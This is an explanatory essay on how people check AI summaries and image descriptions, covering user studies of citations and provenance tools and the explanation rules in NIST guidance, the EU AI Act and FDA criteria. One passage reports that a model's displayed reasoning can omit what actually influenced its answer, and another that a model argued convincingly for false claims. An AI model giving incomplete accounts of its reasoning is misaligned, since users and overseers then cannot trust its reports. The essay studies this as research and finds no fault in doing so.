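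Some readers also mistake supporting details for an account of how the model works. In a think-aloud study by Kim and colleagues, nine of the 16 participants thought ChatGPT's responses at least partly showed how it had arrived at its answers. One reasoned that a citation implies the information came from that source. This inference is unjustified if a program adds the citations after the answer has been generated.

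### Contradictions that readers can see

An explanation that contradicts itself can help expose an error. In the study by Kim and colleagues, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People accepted 70 per cent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83 per cent of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by accident in three questions, so some of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

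Si and colleagues asked people how they had made their decisions. When people who were given only an explanation reached the right verdict even though GPT-3.5's was wrong, they most often said that they had noticed a contradiction (41 per cent of cases). A more capable model will probably contradict itself less within one answer, which would make its remaining errors harder to notice.

A designer can also create a contradiction on purpose. Si and colleagues had GPT-3.5 generate arguments both for and against a claim. This reduced the harm from wrong verdicts but removed much of the benefit from right ones, because the model could generate good arguments for false claims. For example, it misled some readers with a made-up fact about a baseball manager's ranking.

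Showing readers where the summary contradicts its source would be safer, because the model cannot hide a contradiction with better writing.

### Higher trust without a test of accuracy

Some studies test whether people like a checking feature, not whether it helps them find errors. In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026) showed summaries of invented patient records to 46 medical students and doctors. Clicking a sentence in the summary opened the original note and highlighted the most similar sentence. Participants rated the interface's usability 86 out of 100 on average, and said quick access to the evidence made them more willing to rely on the summary.

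The study did not measure how quickly or accurately clinicians checked anything, or whether they noticed unsupported statements. Its authors acknowledge that it cannot show whether the feature helps clinicians find errors. All three disclose that they hold shares in Abstractive Health, which developed the interface, and that two of them founded it.

The method also has a weakness that a usability rating would not reveal. The software classifies a sentence as verified if its cosine similarity to any sentence in the note is at least 0.70. "The council approved repairs to two bridges" might well pass because it is similar to sentence 1, and the interface would then highlight only sentence 1.

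In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at the University of the Arts London tested coloured underlines with 26 creative professionals. Participants developed ideas for scripts about climate change, using an assistant that quoted research documents. One version showed the quotes as plain text with numbered citations. The other underlined each quote in green, yellow or red to show how closely it matched its source, and clicking a quote opened the document at that passage.

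Average trust rose from 4.6 to 5.1 out of 7, and the number of times a participant hovered over a citation or underlined quote rose from 3 to 21. The average number of documents opened rose only from 1.8 to 2.6, which could be chance, and people did not find checking any easier. Part of the rise in hovering came from the study's design, because the plain quotes did not respond to the mouse. People also hovered over red and yellow quotes more often than green ones, which is better evidence that the colours directed their attention.

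The researchers reviewed all 84 quotes marked with a yellow or red warning and found 79 of them faulty. They did not review the roughly 1,250 green quotes or test whether participants kept errors out of their scripts. Green means only that the quoted words occur in the source, not that they support the statement.

### Checking a description without seeing the picture

For a blind user, the cost of verification is much higher, because the only source is a picture that the user cannot see.

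Rahaf Alharbi and colleagues interviewed 26 blind people about how they catch AI errors for *Misfitting With AI* (2024). Participants experimented with the tools, used other senses, compared results from different devices, and chose when to involve sighted people. These strategies suit different situations. If the man with the guitar were in the same room, the user could listen for a dog or touch the chair. Touch doesn't help with a photograph from a friend. Asking the model again takes little effort, but the model may repeat its mistake.

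Asking a sighted person is the most reliable way to check a description, but one may not be available, and the user may not want to share the picture. In Fok and Weld's terms, this check also saves little effort, because someone who can confirm that there is no dog in the photograph could have described it in the first place.

In a 2024 study by Jonggi Hong and Hernisa Kacorri, 12 blind and low-vision people used a program that names objects in front of a camera. They checked its answers by changing the angle, the background and the apparent size of the object, but identified only about half of the errors. Repeating the task made no significant difference. The program named only single objects, and a written description contains more to check.

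People may also explain an error away. In 2017, Haley MacLeod and colleagues observed six blind or visually impaired people reading automatic captions of social media pictures. When a caption didn't fit the rest of the post, the participants tended to invent details that reconciled the two. For example, if a caption mentions a dog and the reader knows that the man in the picture doesn't have one, the reader might assume that he was visiting a friend who does. In a follow-up experiment with 100 people, captions that stressed the chance of error made readers more likely to conclude that the caption was wrong.

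Comparing several descriptions has produced the most promising result so far. Meng Chen, Akhil Iyer and Amy Pavel (2025) built a system that collects several model-written descriptions of the same image and points out where they differ. In a test, 15 blind and low-vision people identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims as with a single description, and 14 of them preferred seeing the variations. They also judged the descriptions less reliable overall, which is appropriate only if they did not become too suspicious of correct claims.

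Like comparing repeated answers from one model, this method misses errors that all the versions share and does not show which version is true. A user who learns that two of five descriptions mention a dog still doesn't know whether there is one, but can now ask a sighted person that one question.

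## What laws and standards require

Many official texts on trustworthy AI call for explanations, but most of these texts are voluntary. The binding rules are narrower, and none of those described here requires an ordinary summariser to show where a statement came from.

### Voluntary principles

In April 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published seven requirements for trustworthy AI. One of them, transparency, has three parts. Traceability means documenting the data and processes behind a system's decisions. Explainability means being able to explain those decisions. Communication means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are.

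Under these guidelines, which create no legal duties, developers and organisations that use AI should be able to give people a suitable explanation whenever a system significantly affects their lives. How much they should explain depends on how serious an error would be, so a summary of a medical record needs more explanation than a summary of a council report. The group accepted that some models cannot be explained, and suggested audits and clear information about a system's abilities instead.

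In January 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary risk management framework for AI, which lists "explainable and interpretable" among seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A July 2024 companion document on generative AI suggests that organisations verify the sources and citations in a system's outputs before release and during use. It also lists gradient methods and removing words among the ways to explain a model. These tasks are for the organisation, which need not show users the results.

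ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification from 2025, describes explanation methods and the purposes they can serve for developers, users, regulators and others. A company has to follow it only if a contract or a regulator requires it. A related standard on terminology, ISO/IEC 22989, defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors influencing its results in a way people can understand. Post-hoc citations, which a program adds to a finished text, do not meet this definition.

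### NIST's four principles applied to three features

Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a NIST report, propose four principles:

1. **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
2. **Meaningful:** the intended audience understands the explanation.
3. **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works.
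4. **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is sufficiently confident.

The first principle sets no standard of quality, so even an incorrect and unintelligible explanation would satisfy it. The table applies all four principles to a citation, a map of which parts of the input influenced the output, and reasoning the model displays before its answer.

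| Feature | Explanation | Meaningful | Explanation accuracy | Knowledge limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | Yes | Yes, if the reader can understand the source | Not guaranteed | No |
| Influence map | Yes | Often not for lay readers | Yes, as far as ablation tests confirm it | No |
| Displayed reasoning | Yes | Usually | Uncertain | Only if the model expresses justified doubt or declines to answer |

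In the council summary, the citation to sentence 1 after "repairs to two bridges" is easy to understand, but it is at best half of an accurate explanation because sentence 4 probably also influenced the model. An influence map could show both sentences, though a press officer might take the highlight on sentence 4 as confirmation that the council approved a second bridge. The experiments with planted hints showed that displayed reasoning, though easy to read, can omit what influenced the answer.

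The fourth principle concerns the whole system. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a bird identification program, which should decline to name a species if the picture shows an apple or the bird is too blurred. An image describer could similarly write that the area beside the chair is too dark to identify. A citation tool comes close to this when it leaves a statement uncited because it found no support, but a missing citation can also be an oversight, as with the correct statement about traffic.

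None of the four principles requires the source to support the output. Phillips and colleagues explicitly separate the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision it explains. A map that correctly traced "two" to sentence 4 could therefore satisfy the first three principles even if the statement were false. Most commercial features instead address whether the source supports the output.

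The report also predates chat assistants, and it describes explanations in which a person and a system question each other as not yet existing. Users can now have such a conversation with any assistant, but the replies may still fail to meet the third principle.

### Three articles of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, came into force in August 2024, with most duties starting later. It distinguishes between providers, which put an AI system on the market or into service under their own name, and deployers, which use one professionally. If a council bought a summariser, the seller would be the provider and the council would be the deployer.

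The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include systems for listed purposes such as recruitment, credit scoring and deciding on public benefits, and certain systems in regulated products such as medical devices.

| Article | Who owes it | To whom | What they owe | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer | Output that the deployer can interpret, and instructions for use | 2 December 2027 for listed purposes; 2 August 2028 for products |
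| 50 | Provider or deployer | People who use the system or see its output | Disclosure that AI is involved | 2 August 2026 |
| 86 | Deployer of a high-risk system for most of the listed purposes | A person adversely affected by a decision | Explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, probably with little effect before December 2027 |

Article 13 requires the instructions to state how accurate the system is and, where applicable, to describe its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The words "where applicable" suggest that a provider must describe an explanation feature if there is one, but does not always have to build one. The article does not prescribe a method, so a provider could use citations, influence maps or something else, as long as deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately.

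The dates for Article 13 come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. It postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the wording of Articles 13 or 86.

Article 86 gives rights to the person affected by a decision. According to Agent Liability EU's guide for deployers, *EU AI Act Article 86*, it applies even if a human makes the decision based on an AI system's output. Suppose an official refuses someone a benefit after reading an assessment by a high-risk system. The applicant could ask for the main reasons for the refusal and the role the assessment played in it. The official would not have to show which words in the file had influenced the model.

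The amendment left Article 86's start date unchanged, but the rules that define high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, so the right to an explanation probably has little practical effect before then. Systems on the market by that time are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

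Data protection law already gives people a related right when a decision about them is fully automated. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that a person in this position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. This comes close to requiring a faithful explanation, since a plausible account of how such checks usually work would not be enough.

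Article 50 is the only one of the three that applies to generative AI in general. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) divide it into four duties:

- Providers must ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious.
- Providers must mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect their artificial origin.
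- Deployers must inform people who are exposed to systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric features.
- Deployers must disclose deepfakes, and AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest.

The marking duty only requires disclosing that a machine produced the output, not how it did so. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) compares the duty to an exam in which the machine must "show its work", which is misleading because showing work means giving the steps that led to the answer.

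### What this means for a summariser or image describer

The AI Act does not require an ordinary summariser or image describer to explain its outputs, but it may require disclosure that AI is involved. If the council's press officer uses a chat assistant, the provider has to make sure she knows it is an AI system. The provider may also have to mark the summary as machine-generated, unless the system does not substantially alter the input or its meaning. The statement about two bridges weakens the argument a provider might make that a summary keeps the meaning of the report.

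The council must disclose that AI wrote a summary it publishes to inform residents, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. A press officer could review the summary, miss the error and publish it without a label. Neither the label nor the review would give residents a link to sentence 4.

The description of the photograph is also generated text, so the marking duty could apply to it. The Act does not require the provider to draw a box around the part of the image described as a dog.

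A summariser can be high-risk because of its purpose, for example if a provider designs it to help an employer evaluate job applicants. Systems that only do narrow or preparatory work and pose no significant risk are exempt, unless they profile people. A provider that relies on this exemption must document its reasoning before putting the system on the market.

The company that supplies the underlying general-purpose model has separate duties to give technical information to companies that build on the model and to publish a summary of the content used for training. That summary covers the training data as a whole, so it would not show why a particular image description includes a dog.

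### Aleph Alpha's forecast

When Aleph Alpha launched its explanation function in April 2023, it said it suspected the coming AI Act would require generative AI to be explainable and traceable. The function linked an output to the passages that had influenced it. The Act did not require such links when it was adopted in 2024, and the July 2026 amendment did not add that requirement, so the forecast was wrong if this is what Aleph Alpha meant by traceability.

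The forecast was partly right, in a weaker sense. Marking lets people trace a text to a machine, though not to a source. High-risk systems will have to keep automatic logs so that others can trace how they operated, and Article 13 will require their output to be interpretable. But the high-risk rules do not cover most generative AI, and the amendment postponed them by 16 months for the listed purposes and by a year for products.

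The law therefore gave Aleph Alpha much less of an advantage than the company had hoped. A competitor could offer an ordinary summariser in Europe without an influence map, and OpenAI did not have to adopt similar technology, although the press had predicted that it probably would.

### The American test for clinical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Under a law from 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets four criteria. The current interpretation is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January. The guidance is not binding, but the criteria are law:

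1. The software does not analyse medical images or signals, such as an electrocardiogram.
2. It works with medical information, such as patient records, studies and guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they do not primarily rely on it.

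Software that fails a criterion can still be sold legally, but it counts as a device, and the developer may first need the FDA's clearance or approval. The fourth criterion therefore offers developers a way to avoid regulation by giving clinicians enough information to check a recommendation, rather than imposing a general duty to explain.

Two examples in the FDA's guidance show that the sources software provides can affect whether it is a device. In the first, software ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies. The clinician can read the full reports, with a short summary of each study's strength, and see which studies best match the patient, so the software meets the fourth criterion. In the second, software ranks depression treatments in much the same way but does not provide the full reports or identify the best matches, so it is a device. In effect, the FDA requires citations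 that lead to the evidence and show why it is relevant.

In a third example, a program recommends follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. It fails partly because clinicians cannot see which variables most influenced a recommendation. They also lack details of what the program takes from the patient's record and of the data used to develop and test it. An influence map might show which variables mattered most, but not the other missing details.

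The FDA also considers how much time a clinician has to decide. It warns that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions, gets worse when a decision is urgent. Software for time-critical decisions therefore fails the fourth criterion, however good its explanations are. According to the National Law Review, the 2026 guidance removed most of the language under which such software would also automatically fail the third criterion.

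This test depends on what the software is meant to enable, not on whether clinicians check anything, which is its weakness. The FDA notes that developers may need usability testing "in some cases". In the experiments described earlier, many people never opened the sources they were given, so software could pass with links that clinicians seldom use.

Under the first criterion, no explanation can exempt software that describes X-rays. A program that marks a suspected nodule is a device even if it places every box correctly. The FDA is more lenient with software that only summarises a radiologist's written findings and adds a diagnostic recommendation for the radiologist to review. It does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. If the program also analyses the image, the FDA will regulate it.

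Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers also counts as a device, because the exemption covers only tools for health professionals. Under other policies, the FDA may not enforce device rules for some of this patient and caregiver software.

### Whether trust needs explanation

Some researchers doubt that explanations are necessary for trust. In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued in the *Hastings Center Report* that medicine should value measured accuracy more than explainability. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. They have also used ineffective or harmful treatments because the theories behind them seemed plausible. London warned that requiring explanations could deprive patients of a more accurate system and give them an account that may be incomplete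 or wrong.

London would limit each system to the specific tasks for which tests have shown it to be reliable. He also warns against treating the correlations it finds as causes.

This condition is hard for a general summariser to meet. A drug trial tests one treatment for a defined group of patients, but an assistant may summarise a council report, a contract and a medical record within an hour. The result also depends on how testers count errors, as with the two audits of Google's AI Overviews. A claim that a summariser is "95 per cent reliable" means little unless it comes with the task and the method used to count errors.

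The main argument for explanations is that users have to judge individual outputs, while reliability is measured across many. Suppose 99 per cent of a summariser's statements are correct and the council publishes 1,000 of them a year. The press officer can expect about ten errors from that figure, but she needs sentences 1 and 4 to see that "two bridges" is one of them.

Summaries also differ from London's medical examples. A doctor who prescribes lithium cannot know in advance whether it will help a patient, so trial results are the best evidence available, but the press officer can compare the summary with the report. Reliability is a much better guide when there is nothing to check an output against, as with a forecast, or when the user cannot check it, as when a blind person is given a description of a photograph.

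Supporters of explanation concede that it is not always necessary. Phillips and colleagues recognise that some AI systems may not require it. In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, who argued for more rigorous research on interpretable models, wrote that explanation is unnecessary when errors have no significant consequences, or when the problem is well studied and the system has proved itself in practice. A bad explanation can also be worse than none, as some of the experiments described earlier showed.

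The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to closed-box models, whose workings people cannot inspect. According to Phillips and colleagues, she recommends avoiding them in high-stakes decisions unless someone can prove that no interpretable model is equally accurate. She also disputes the assumption that interpretable models must be less accurate. Her position is easier to defend for a credit score based on a few variables than for summarising text, where the leading models are all large neural networks.

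People affected by a decision may need an explanation even if the system is reliable. An applicant refused a loan needs to know the reason so that they can correct a mistake in their file or contest the refusal. They gain little from knowing that the bank's model is right 99 per cent of the time. Sandra Wachter and colleagues argue that a counterfactual explanation, such as the smaller loan amount the bank would have approved, is sufficient and does not have to reveal how the model works.

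Under the FDA's rules, software may avoid device regulation if clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations. If they cannot, the developer can still sell it as a device, and the FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to be both appropriately accurate and transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output. It does not impose either requirement on an ordinary summariser.
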